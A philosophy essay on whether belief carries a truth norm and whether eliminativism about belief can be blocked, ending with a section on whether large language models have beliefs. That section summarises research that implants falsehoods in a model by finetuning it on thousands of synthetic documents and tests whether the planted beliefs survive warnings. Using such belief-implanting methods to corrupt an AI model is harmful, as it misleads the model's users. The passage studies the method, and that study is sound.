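Outside deliberation, wishes can influence belief. Ann might come to believe that the library is open because she wants it to be, as long as she doesn't notice this happening. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, explain why this is a problem for accounts that define belief by dispositions alone. If beliefs by definition respond only to considerations that bear on truth, then the results of wishful thinking aren't beliefs. If they need only do so for the most part,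 then wishes should sometimes sway conscious deliberation too, and apparently they never do.

Shah explains both facts by proposing that the concept of belief includes the norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. When Ann deliberates about what to believe, she uses this concept, so she applies the norm and considers only whether the library is open. In wishful thinking, she doesn't use the concept, so the norm has no influence. If this is the best explanation, then our concept of belief includes a norm, and the merely evaluative reading is wrong at least about the concept.

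The weak point is the step from applying a norm to obeying it. Steglich-Petersen and Conor McHugh argue that people knowingly break norms they accept. You may agree that one ought to assert only what is true and still tell a friend that you love his haircut when you don't. If there is a truth norm for belief, why can't Ann accept it and still decide, just this once, to believe what is pleasant? Steglich-Petersen adds that if she can't possibly break the truth norm, it is doubtful whether it is a norm.

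Cowie and Greenberg turn this into a dilemma. To explain why deliberation is always transparent, Shah needs the principle that anyone who judges something to be correct will be motivated to do it. That principle is too strong, because depression and weakness of will can prevent the motivation. If he restricts the principle to rational people, the truth norm explains only why rational deliberation is transparent. A simpler account can explain that by saying that rational beliefs, though not all beliefs, respond only to considerations that bear on truth.

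Shah and Velleman suggest a different weakening, on which someone who applies the truth norm can't at the same time be trying only to satisfy some unrelated norm. Cowie and Greenberg answer that this would still allow Ann to be moved partly by the evidence and partly by her wishes, which transparency rules out.

Shah could instead insist that belief is special, and that nobody can believe something while judging the belief to be incorrect. Cowie and Greenberg reply with the example of David Hume, who judged that he had no reason to believe in an external world but couldn't help believing in it. This shows that someone can keep a belief that they judge unfavourably, but Hume didn't reach the belief by deliberating, and transparency is about deliberation. So Shah may be entitled to a stronger principle than they allow. He would still have to explain why belief is special, and once he had, it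 would no longer be obvious that the norm adds anything.

### Saying that it is raining and that you don't believe it

The same dilemma applies to an argument from a puzzle named after G. E. Moore. It would be absurd for Ann to think, "The library is shut, but I don't believe it is." Yet the thought could easily be true, since the library may be shut without her believing it. The absurdity doesn't come only from rules of conversation, because the thought is just as strange if she keeps it to herself.

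A truth norm doesn't obviously explain this. If it is correct to believe whatever is true, then by accepting that the library is shut, Ann commits herself to the thought, "It is correct to believe that the library is shut, but I don't believe it." But Cowie and Greenberg point out that people often have thoughts of this form without absurdity. For example, someone who thinks "I ought to give money to charity, but I don't" may be honest and accurate about themselves.

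Adding a principle about motivation doesn't help. Perhaps it is irrational to judge that you ought to give and then not give, but it isn't irrational to notice that you do this. To explain Moore's puzzle, we would need the principle that no rational person judges that she is failing to do what is correct, and the charity example counts against that. Even if the principle were true, it would imply that an irrational person could have Ann's absurd thought, whereas Cowie and Greenberg suspect that nobody could.

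They have shown that two arguments for the truth norm fail, or at least need premises that few people would accept, but they have not shown that there is no such norm. The merely evaluative reading still needs its own explanation of transparency. Steglich-Petersen's idea of an aim may provide one. Shah objects that an aim should work the same way inside and outside deliberation. But an aim can belong either to a person or to a system within her. When Ann deliberates, she is herself trying to find out whether the library is open, and she can't knowingly treat her own wishes as a way of finding out. Wishful thinking occurs when the system that forms her beliefs goes wrong without her knowledge. This explains the difference between the two cases without appealing to an "ought".

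### Why evidence bears on belief and not on imagining

A snowdrift is decisive evidence against the belief that snow is black, but it gives no grounds for criticizing someone who only imagines that snow is black. Defenders of normative accounts can explain this difference by saying that belief is subject to a truth norm and imagining isn't. Someone who rejects such norms has to explain it another way.

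Papineau finds it in what beliefs are for. Each desire has the function of producing actions with a particular result, such as getting food. Beliefs have no particular results of their own, but help whichever desires are active to select actions that will satisfy them. To do this, they have to carry information about the person's surroundings, so evidence rather than wishes must control them. If Ann wants a novel and believes the library is open, she will walk there. If wanting the novel could make her believe this, she would often find it closed. Imagining doesn't have this function, so it doesn't fail in the same way when it departs from the facts. By "function" Papineau means the effect for which evolution or some similar process selected a state. Having such a function implies nothing about what ought to happen, since evolution has also selected hormones that make people aggressive towards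 their competitors.

One objection is that belief isn't the only attitude that guides action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that pretending and accepting something for practical purposes also dispose people to act as if it were true. A child who pretends that a log is a horse will ride it. But she won't try to feed it real hay or expect it to be gone in the morning, because her pretence guides her only within the game, while her beliefs about logs guide her even there. Bergamaschi Ganapini makes the same point about reasoning, saying that other attitudes always come with some restriction on their use. So a functional account can distinguish belief from similar attitudes, as long as it covers everything the attitude does and not just one action.

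The merely evaluative view can also explain why the evidence usually matters to Ann's beliefs. Her beliefs guide what she does, she can't foresee which of them she will need, and mistakes can cause harm. She therefore has a good reason to keep her beliefs generally in line with the evidence, and other people have a reason to criticise her when she doesn't. But this reason doesn't hold in every case. Suppose Ann reads a reliable list of the Assyrian kings but, by some quirk, keeps a belief that contradicts it and will never matter to anyone. On a functional account, her belief is false and something in her has malfunctioned, but the account gives no grounds for claiming that she ought to have believed the list. Papineau accepts this result, but people who find it incredible have a reason to look for a norm in belief itself.

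## Which reading would block the elimination of beliefs

The philosophers in this dispute disagree about why Ann ought to revise her beliefs, but nearly all of them assume she has some. Eliminativists hold that she has never believed that today is Sunday and so can't be breaking any requirement that comes with believing it. Whether norms could block the elimination of beliefs depends on how the eliminativist argues and on how the norms relate to belief.

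### The argument that there are no beliefs

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the best-known version of the argument, and Stich gave another in his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Both have roughly this form:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, which posits beliefs and desires to explain and predict what people do.
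2. This theory is radically false.
3. If a theory is radically false, the states it posits don't exist.
4. So there are no beliefs or desires.

To support the first premise, Churchland lists some laws that people rely on without stating them. One is that anyone who fears that p wants p to be false. Another, which covers Ann's case, is that anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q, "barring confusion, distraction, etc." Zangwill thinks Ann has broken a requirement, but Churchland treats the law as a generalisation about what people do, and Ann as one of the exceptions it allows for. He compares this law with the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the psychological law relies on logical relations between propositions.

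Some philosophers, including Karl Popper, thought that the normative character of the mind would prevent any descriptive theory from replacing folk psychology. Churchland answers, much as Rey does, that a law can rely on logical relations without being normative, just as the gas laws rely on arithmetic. In his view, norms come in only because we happen to value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes. It also describes some that we don't value, such as that someone who learns that he can't have what he wants with all his heart will be shattered, unless he has unusual strength of character. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a norm from the form of the law, but it doesn't affect Zangwill, who thinks that the requirement applies to Ann whether or not the law is true.

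The second premise is the most controversial. Churchland complains that folk psychology explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what happens in mental illness, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It is especially bad at explaining learning, because it treats learning as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes, and infants have to learn how to do that too. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it now covers less than it once did, when people explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. It also stands apart from chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, which all fit together. Churchland compares it to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. Still, he concludes only that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination".

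Defenders of folk psychology reply that a theory can leave many things unexplained without being false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*. A theory of the tides, for example, is no worse for failing to explain earthquakes. And folk psychology predicts many things well. If Ann says she will meet you outside the library at ten, she will usually be there. Eliminativists answer that people also overestimated the success of earlier theories, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.

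Stich had a different reason for the second premise. Horgan and Woodward summarise it as the claim that a mature cognitive psychology won't posit any states that we could identify with beliefs. Folk psychology sorts beliefs by what they are about. Stich thought this was too vague for science, ignored features that make a causal difference, and failed when applied to young children and people with mental illnesses. But this alone wouldn't show that there are no beliefs. Stich himself recognised that the categories "chair" and "clothing" are no use to science either, even though chairs and clothes exist.

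In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich discusses a more direct argument that he had published with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have relied on either belief or both, and there is a fact about which it was. But in some connectionist models of memory, which are networks of many simple linked units, the same connections store everything the network has learned. Stich and his co-authors argued that in such a network there is no fact about which stored item led to the conclusion. If human memory works like this, we don't have the separate inner causes that folk psychology describes.

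Andy Clark suggests that we could still find out which belief was responsible by asking what Clouseau would have concluded without it. Stich replies that this test can give the wrong answer. Clouseau may have relied only on his belief about the train, but if he had lacked it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Other philosophers deny that common sense requires separate inner causes. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, for example, defends an account of commonsense psychology that the connectionist argument can't refute.

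Even if folk psychology is radically false, the third premise is open to doubt. Physicists who corrected very mistaken theories of light didn't conclude that there was no light, whereas doctors who stopped explaining strange behaviour by demonic possession did conclude that there were no demons. Eliminativists need a reason to think that beliefs are more like demons than like light.

By the time he wrote *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich doubted that anyone could supply a theory of reference that settles whether beliefs exist. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, a few mistakes in the theory are enough to show that they don't exist, and most of what we now believe in is at risk. William Lycan suggests instead that "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state, even if common sense is wrong about most of its properties. Stich objects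 that if words work like that, it isn't clear why we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists and is the gas we now call oxygen. He suspects that our ordinary notion of reference gives no answer in such cases, and that eliminativism would then be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we don't need an agreed theory of reference to know that "demon" refers to nothing. That is true, but it doesn't tell us what to say about beliefs, which are a less extreme case.

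### Whether folk psychology is for prediction

Zangwill attacks the first premise. When Ann attributes a belief to herself, she isn't usually trying to predict her own behaviour. She may think, "I believe that it's Sunday and that the library is shut on Sundays, so I ought to conclude that it's shut," and then draw that conclusion. Zangwill holds that people who reason self-consciously think their attitudes subject them to norms, and try to follow those norms. On his deliberative view, helping them do this is the main purpose of folk psychology when they apply it to themselves. Evidence that folk psychology predicts badly would then be as irrelevant as evidence that a moral code fails to predict crime.

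He agrees that people also use folk psychology to predict what others will do. If you know what Ann believes, and that she tends to comply with the norms her beliefs impose, you can often work out what she will do. But attributing a belief to her doesn't imply that she has this tendency, just as saying that a burglar has a duty not to steal doesn't imply that he tends to respect it.

To show that deliberation comes first, Zangwill imagines people living alone on desert islands. They would have nobody else to predict, but they would still have to reason, so they would need to apply folk psychology to themselves. He finds it much harder to imagine people who applied it only to others, since they would have a conception of other minds but never reason.

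Zangwill's example is less decisive than he thinks. A woman alone on an island might well want to predict her own behavior. If she knows she forgets things, she will scratch a map to the spring on a rock. Reasoning also probably doesn't always involve applying the concept of belief. Ann can think, "It's Sunday, and the library is shut on Sundays, so it's shut," which is a thought about the library, not herself. Small children presumably reason like this before they can think about beliefs at all. Zangwill's description fits people who stop to examine their own attitudes, but much ordinary reasoning doesn't seem to require the concept he wants to protect.

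The deliberative view also goes beyond Zangwill's claim about the essence of belief. Norms could be essential to belief without being part of how people think of it, just as being H2O was never part of the ordinary concept of water. Folk psychology could then still be a predictive theory about states whose essential norms nobody had noticed. Zangwill therefore adds that people conceive of attitudes as imposing norms. He calls this addition plausible and supports it with his account of reasoning. But it commits him to a conceptual link between beliefs and requirements, and Steglich-Petersen relied on that sort of link in accusing him of violating Hume's law.

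Even with the addition, the answer has a gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativism requires only that our concept of belief sets some conditions and that nothing comes close to meeting them, so it doesn't depend on folk psychology being a predictive theory. Nobody uses the concept of a cherub to predict anything, but that is no reason to think that cherubs exist. A concept can even be mainly for deliberation and still apply to nothing. Suppose villagers never try to predict what the spirit in their river will do, but always consider what they owe it before they build a bridge. If there is no spirit, they owe it nothing, however important the concept is to their decisions.

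So to defeat the scientific arguments, Zangwill needs the stronger premise that our concept of belief sets no condition that a discovery about causes could show to be unmet. His account of deliberation doesn't establish this, and seems to count against it. Ann sees what she ought to conclude and concludes it because she sees this. Zangwill himself suggests that people may sometimes infer things because they are rationally required to. If neuroscientists found that nothing of this kind ever happened in anyone, they would refute the deliberative picture along with the predictive one.

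### Whether anyone can think that nothing is rational

Zangwill's other answer is that eliminativists defeat themselves. This type of objection is much older than Churchland's paper. C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that anyone who denies that mental states exist must say that people misjudge what exists, and a misjudgement is itself a mental state.

Lynne Baker developed the standard version in *Saving Belief* (1987). If eliminativism is true, nobody asserts anything, and no belief is true or supported by evidence. But eliminativists seem to assert their view, believe it, and offer evidence for it. Churchland had already discussed a similar objection, that the sentence "There are no beliefs" is a meaningless string of marks unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate.

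He replies that this objection assumes a theory of meaning that eliminativists reject. He illustrates the problem with an example from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that a substance called vital spirit made living things alive. Someone who denied that it existed might have been told that, if he was right, he had no vital spirit, so he must be dead and his words were only noise. This argument is obviously bad because it relies on the theory of life that the denier rejects.

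We can now say what makes a person alive without mentioning vital spirit, but nobody has explained what it is to assert something without mentioning beliefs, intentions, or anything like them. However, a seventeenth-century critic of vital spirit couldn't have explained life without it either, and he would still have been right to reject it. So the lack of an alternative makes eliminativism harder to accept but doesn't make it incoherent.

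The same is true of a more sophisticated objection by Boghossian. He argues that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences, and that one can't deny that sentences have content without relying on notions such as truth and reference. Michael Devitt and Rey reply that eliminativists can try to explain language without these notions. They think the difficulty of doing so makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

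Zangwill concedes that eliminativists can refuse to describe themselves as asserting or believing anything. He therefore looks at the matter from the eliminativist's own point of view. Slagle (2020), in *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating*, similarly argues that people can't even consider eliminativism privately without using the categories it rejects. Zangwill's version concerns one category in particular, rationality. If Ann were an eliminativist, it would apply to her as follows:

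1. If Ann reasons her way to eliminativism, she takes it to be rational for her to accept it.
2. What it is rational for her to accept depends on requirements or permissions that her beliefs and perceptual experiences impose on her.
3. If eliminativism is true, she has no such states, so nothing is rational for her to accept.
4. So she has to think that it is rational for her to think that nothing is rational, and she can't rationally think that.

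Zangwill calls this "the normative cogito". Descartes could coherently think that John didn't exist, but not that he himself didn't exist. Ann can likewise think that no rational norms apply to other people, but she can't think she has a reason to believe this about herself.

This improves on Baker's version because the eliminativist can't dismiss it as someone else's unfair description. Churchland presumably thinks his own arguments are good. But the second step is that there are no rational norms without attitudes. This goes beyond Zangwill's Normative Essentialism, which is only the view that beliefs bring norms with them. It relies on Zangwill's view that all rational norms are horizontal, which Normative Essentialism doesn't need.

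Churchland rejects the second step. He thinks our present idea of rationality is superficial, and neuroscience will give us a better one, which won't mention propositions. Eliminativism, he writes, "does not imply the end of our normative concerns". So he can think his theory is well supported, by standards we can't yet state properly. Zangwill answers that epistemic justification is, by definition, the norm that applies to people in virtue of their beliefs and experiences. If so, Churchland contradicts himself. But someone who doubts that there are beliefs has little reason to accept this definition, so the argument is again open to the charge of begging the question.

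Zangwill concludes that eliminativism must be false if Normative Essentialism is true, but even if his whole argument works, it shows only that nobody can rationally think that it is rational to accept eliminativism. A proposition can be true even if nobody can rationally accept it. Ann's blindspot about the unnoticed rain, for example, was a truth that she couldn't sensibly accept. Descartes's example is different, because thinking "I don't exist" guarantees that the thinker exists, whereas thinking "nothing is rational" guarantees that something is rational only if the thought is itself rational.

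An eliminativist could therefore stop claiming to have reasons. This would be awkward for someone who argues for eliminativism, but they could present their arguments as a problem for everyone else. People who accept the ordinary norms of evidence, they could say, ought by those norms to give up beliefs. Zangwill has made eliminativism very uncomfortable to hold, but he hasn't shown that people have beliefs.

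### Four threats to belief

Zangwill admits that his answer to the scientific arguments leaves open two other routes to elimination. The folk theory of rationality may be radically false, as Stich argues in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, or there may be no true normative judgements at all. Together with predictive failure and the lack of matching states in the brain, these make four threats. Zangwill doesn't compare the rival readings' defences against them. The verdicts in the following table are inferred from the positions, and defenders of those positions might not accept them.

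| | Folk psychology predicts badly | No brain states match beliefs | The folk theory of rationality is radically false | There are no norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive, with compliance or a disposition** | Exposed if people don't fit the pattern | Exposed if the pattern needs matching inner causes | Exposed if the concept includes the false theory | Exposed |
| **Constitutive, with subjection only** | Safe | Safe unless whatever puts people under the norms is missing | Exposed if the concept includes the false theory | Exposed |
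| **Consequential** | Safe unless the nature of belief is a predictive role | Exposed if the nature of belief is a causal role | Exposed if the concept includes the false theory | Exposed |
| **Merely evaluative** | Depends on how much the role of belief requires | Depends on how much the role of belief requires | Safe | Safe |

A reading can make norms essential to belief and still fail to block elimination. Suppose that a witch is by definition a woman who has promised to serve the devil and is therefore bound to obey him. Witches could often disobey without making this definition wrong. But there are no witches, because nobody has made such a promise to the devil. Zangwill imagines an eliminativist arguing similarly that the essential norms of attitudes don't matter if there are no attitudes. He answers that we first have to know what folk psychology is committed to. He is right, but then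 whether elimination is blocked depends on what our concept of belief requires, and not on the claim that norms are essential to belief.

### Bad predictions and missing brain states

If believers must be mostly rational, an eliminativist could argue against the existence of beliefs by showing that people aren't. Suppose that people so rarely did what their supposed beliefs and desires made reasonable that nobody could use these attitudes to predict or interpret them. On Davidson's view, they would have no beliefs. Experiments on reasoning haven't shown anything like this. But the fact that people are fairly coherent blocks this argument, and the thesis that coherence is a norm for belief adds no further protection.

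Missing brain states are less of a threat to a view like Davidson's, if it requires only the right pattern in what people say and do. Stich concedes something similar about Dennett's account of attitudes. If organisms count as having beliefs as long as they behave appropriately, no discovery about the mechanisms behind their behaviour could show that they have none. But this protection comes from requiring so little of the mechanisms, so a philosopher who thought that the pattern had nothing to do with norms would have the same protection.

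Wedgwood can attribute ordinary irrationality to interference, but people must still have rational dispositions, and he doubts that a lucky collection of separate ones would be enough. This makes his account of rational dispositions more demanding, and so easier for scientific findings to threaten. Suppose psychologists discovered that people have only separate dispositions, and that nothing unifies how Ann responds to newspapers, notices and librarians. Wedgwood would then have to say either that nobody has beliefs or that separate dispositions are enough after all.

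The strong form that Zangwill abandoned is better at blocking elimination. If having a belief just is being subject to certain requirements, nothing in the brain has to play a particular causal role. Something must still explain why the requirements apply to Ann and not to her chair, since Zangwill holds that normative facts depend on non-normative ones. Scientists might discover that Ann lacks whatever explains this, but only if they knew what to look for. The strong form doesn't specify that, which is part of why it is hard to refute.

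In the weak form, the requirements arise from belief's non-normative nature, and science might find that nothing has that nature. If the nature of belief is a causal role, and nothing in anyone plays that role, then nobody has beliefs, and no requirements arise from them. Zangwill leaves open what the nature of belief is, so he isn't committed to a causal role, but he also can't be sure that science won't find that nature missing. Neither he nor Steglich-Petersen mentions this disadvantage of moving from the strong form to the weak one.

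He could reply that "belief" means whatever state generates the right requirements, much as Lycan thinks it refers to whatever information-bearing state beliefs turn out to be. If neuroscientists then found that human memory was nothing like what common sense supposes, they would have discovered what beliefs are, not that there are none. This is probably his best defence, but it doesn't depend on norms, since someone who thinks belief is only a causal role can say the same about whatever state roughly plays that role.

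A defender of the merely evaluative reading would answer the first two threats by saying that belief requires little of the brain. If belief requires separate, sentence-like structures in the brain, connectionist models are a serious worry. But if it requires only what Papineau suggests, a state that carries information and helps a person's desires select actions, it is hard to imagine research showing that nobody has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who think folk psychology is "austere" in this way, committing us to so little that almost any neuroscience would be compatible with it.

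Churchland warns that alchemists could have used the same approach to defend their theory against modern chemistry. They thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. They could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was only a functional state, defined by tendencies such as reflecting light and melting when heated. This would have protected their theory from chemistry, since many substances do have those tendencies, but it would not have improved the theory.

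The warning shows that we can't save beliefs merely by weakening what we mean by the word until something fits. Whatever remains must still serve the purpose for which people wanted the concept. If you say that Ann stayed at home because she believed the library was shut, something about her has to account for her staying at home. A state that carries information and guides her actions would do this, but a mere tendency to stay at home on Sundays would not, just as saying that a metal shines because it tends to reflect light explains nothing.

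So the premise that blocks the scientific arguments is that our concept of belief requires little of the brain. Philosophers can accept this premise on any of the readings, but none of the readings implies it. The strong form comes closest to implying it because it drops all causal conditions from the definition, but this also makes it hard to say why Ann is under any requirements.

### Mistaken norms and missing norms

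The other two threats come from philosophy. If our concept of belief includes a theory about what rationality requires, the theory might be wrong. Perhaps people think of the requirement on Ann as narrow in scope when it is wide. Nobody would conclude from a mistake like this that she had no beliefs. But it is unclear how large a mistake would have to be to support that conclusion, so Stich's question about reference comes up again.

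Zangwill adds to his claim about essence that we conceive of beliefs as imposing particular requirements, which makes this threat worse. If norms were essential to belief but not part of our concept of it, people with a false theory of those norms would be wrong about what their beliefs required of them, but they would still have beliefs. A false theory of water, similarly, doesn't imply that there is no water. But if the requirements are part of the concept, it is possible that no state imposes them, and then nothing would fit the concept. Zangwill needs the addition to reply to Churchland and Stich, but it exposes him to another kind of eliminativist.

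He could retreat to the claim that we conceive of beliefs as imposing some requirements or other. But desires and intentions impose requirements too, so this claim would no longer distinguish beliefs from desires. The self-refutation argument doesn't help him either. Someone who thinks the folk theory of rationality is radically false can accept a different theory, and think it is rational by that theory's standards to reject the folk theory.

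On the merely evaluative reading, a false theory of rationality does not threaten the existence of beliefs. Beliefs are what they are because of their role in a person's thinking and behaviour. If people have been criticising one another by the wrong standards, they should use better ones or stop criticising.

The same goes for the view that there are no norms at all. If that view is true, it is never true that Ann ought to revise her beliefs, but on the merely evaluative reading she still has beliefs. On the constitutive and consequential readings she has none, because a state that brings no norms with it isn't a belief. A philosopher who holds one of these readings can argue instead that there must be norms, because Ann plainly has beliefs. But it would be surprising if Ann's believing that it is Sunday were enough to show that there are norms.

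Zangwill's normative cogito is more useful against this threat than against Churchland, because someone who denies all norms can't appeal to better future norms. But they may deny that rationality is a matter of norms. If, as Steglich-Petersen suggests, rationality is only a matter of how to reach the truth, they could consistently think their denial rational, in the sense that it was likely to be true.

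He also describes Kolodny's explanation of why rationality seems to give us reasons even if it doesn't. According to Kolodny, rational requirements come from people's own beliefs about what they have reason to do. So whenever a requirement applies to Ann, she will believe that she has a reason to comply with it, whether or not she has one. This explanation assumes that people have beliefs, so an eliminativist can't use it. But it weakens Zangwill's case against someone who accepts that people have beliefs and doubts that we have reasons to be rational, because it would show why such reasons seem unavoidable to Ann without implying that there are any.

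### Reasons without beliefs

On the merely evaluative reading, the norms for beliefs have their source elsewhere, so they might still apply to people who had no beliefs. Zangwill's argument rules this out. Churchland imagines a future neuroscience in which the states that guide us are complex "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. On this theory, a sentence that someone confidently accepts is only a one-dimensional projection of such a solid and leaves out most of its structure. He adds that standards of intellectual virtue would then apply to the solids.

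Suppose Churchland is right, and a doctor gives a patient ten times the correct dose. She has no false belief about the dose, because she has no beliefs. But the patient's life still matters, so she ought to have checked the label, and she ought to have been in a state that would have led her to give the right amount. Papineau already derives what doctors ought to believe from values like this, so he could allow that some reasons would survive the elimination of beliefs. An eliminativist who agreed with him about where reasons come from could say the same, and could consistently think there was good reason to accept Churchland's theory, in whatever sense of "accept" the new science allowed.

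Some norms would not survive in a recognisable form. In another of his scenarios, Churchland imagines people replacing ordinary language with a system whose strings aren't true or false and don't entail one another. These people could still be careful or careless, and could still harm their patients by being careless. But a truth norm would have nothing to apply to. They also couldn't break the requirement that Ann breaks, because they would have no "if p then q" from which to fail to draw a conclusion.

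## What each reading implies for AI systems

Churchland imagined people who had given up sentences that are true or false. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces many such sentences, but it is unclear whether it has any beliefs for them to express.

Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose Ann's library puts one on its website. Ann asks about today's opening hours, and the chatbot replies that it is Sunday and that the library is shut on Sundays. She then asks where to return her books, and it tells her to bring them to the desk this afternoon. If the chatbot has beliefs, it seems to have broken the same requirement that Ann broke. If it has no beliefs, it is a poor chatbot but has not reasoned badly.

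A language model trained to predict the next word might keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that people who dismiss this possibility because a model only predicts the next word confuse the goal of its training with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured our ancestors for reproducing, not for believing truths, but they still came to track the truth in some areas. Whether any language model does so is an empirical matter, and the evidence needed to settle it depends on the reading.

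### Whether the answers fit together

If believers must mostly comply with rational norms, as Davidson thinks, then we should look for coherence by checking whether a model's answers agree with one another, survive rephrasing of the question, and match its choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, giving nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged patients' risk of chronic kidney disease from their details and predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They also read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf.

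For each case, the researchers asked the model for three probability estimates and 13 decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one prompt, the model was to act if the probability was above 1/3. In another, it could take a bet that would win two points or lose one. In another, missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. Anyone trying to get the best average result would treat these three alike.

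Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 outputs. They estimated the number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. They measured how often the predictions ranked cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a wording or domain that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weaker models often required a higher probability to bet on something than to act on an equivalent instruction, but the strongest models hardly did this.

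This is close to what Davidson's interpreter does, and the test could have failed, as it largely did with the weakest models. But it covers only part of what Davidson requires. All 16 outputs concern a single question, such as whether this player is the werewolf, while Davidson also expects a belief to fit with beliefs about other things. A model could get a perfect score and still never combine "today is Sunday" with "the library is shut on Sundays" to conclude that the library is shut today.

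*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used 30 scenarios about future events to test whether three models' estimates for different propositions obeyed three rules of probability. One of these is the rule that most of the students broke in the Linda experiment. The test draws on the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model puts the probability that the library will open on Monday at 60%, and the probability that it won't at 50%. A bettor who treated these estimates as fair prices would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the library opens and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, spending £1.10 to get back exactly £1 either way.

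When the researchers asked for each estimate in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for the estimates in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

People also break the rules of probability, which alone doesn't show that they lack beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the related point that someone can sincerely hold and act on mutually inconsistent estimates. Davidson requires only overall coherence, so he could probably count the strongest models as passing this part of his test, at least within a conversation. On his view, the evidence therefore favours the conclusion that these models have beliefs, though a study of how models connect beliefs about different subjects could still overturn it.

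Smolin and Wilder are more cautious. They say they evaluate belief attributions in "purely predictive terms", and that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic has little room for doubt if there is nothing more to someone's beliefs than what a fully informed interpreter could discover. But Davidson also held that we identify beliefs first by their causal relations to objects and events. Someone who takes that seriously will ask whether a model that has only read about rain is connected to rain in the right way, and we can't settle that question by showing that the model is coherent.

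Even a perfect coherence score would show only that the model's outputs form a pattern, as the lengths of rods do, not that the model is obliged to produce it. So on the compliance reading, we can decide whether a model has beliefs without first deciding whether coherence is a norm.

### Four standards for an inner state

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour is enough to go on. Nobody can get a language model to reveal its opinions by paying it for accurate forecasts, since it can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look for an internal representation of truth, and suggest four standards for counting it as belief-like:

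- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: it marks sentences consistently, including paraphrases and sentences built with "and" or "not".
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

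The more fully a representation meets each standard, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

Researchers usually search for such representations with a probe, a small separate program trained to distinguish true sentences from false ones using only the numbers inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested one set of probes that seemed to work well. The original data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but wasn't truth. Coherence isn't enough to identify a representation of truth either, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent.

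Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy and coherence with Davidson's principle of charity. But they chose their standards partly to be useful to people studying models. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training, but preferred accuracy partly because it is easier to test. That is sensible for their purposes, but a standard that depends on the needs of interpreters is not obviously a norm for believers, as Stich suggested in his objection to charity. Wedgwood would choose reasonableness over accuracy, because a thinker given misleading evidence can be perfectly rational and mostly wrong.

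### Evidence that ought to change the answer

On Wedgwood's view, the important question is whether a model stops relying on a claim when it ought to. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came close to testing this while studying whether training can make a model believe a falsehood, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each of 24 falsehoods, they wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The trained models repeated the claims and also used them in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

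The researchers then told each model, "You were just finetuned on something false," and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the number of answers that fitted the falsehood. Most of the implanted claims also survived four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate experiment, giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference. The models mainly gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

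Slocum and colleagues treat this robustness as a sign of deep belief. On Wedgwood's view, it seems to count against deep belief. If you learn that someone has been making things up, you have a reason to distrust what they told you. A model that carries on despite such a warning is like Schnurr's creature Defins, who ignores evidence that her sources are unreliable. One could defend the model by saying that one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence against 40,000 documents, but the sentence calls those same documents into question.

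But the experiment with suicide notes showed that people do the same thing, and nobody concludes that its subjects had no beliefs about their own ability. So the cake experiment suggests that models can be insensitive to an important kind of defeater, but not that they are less sensitive than people.

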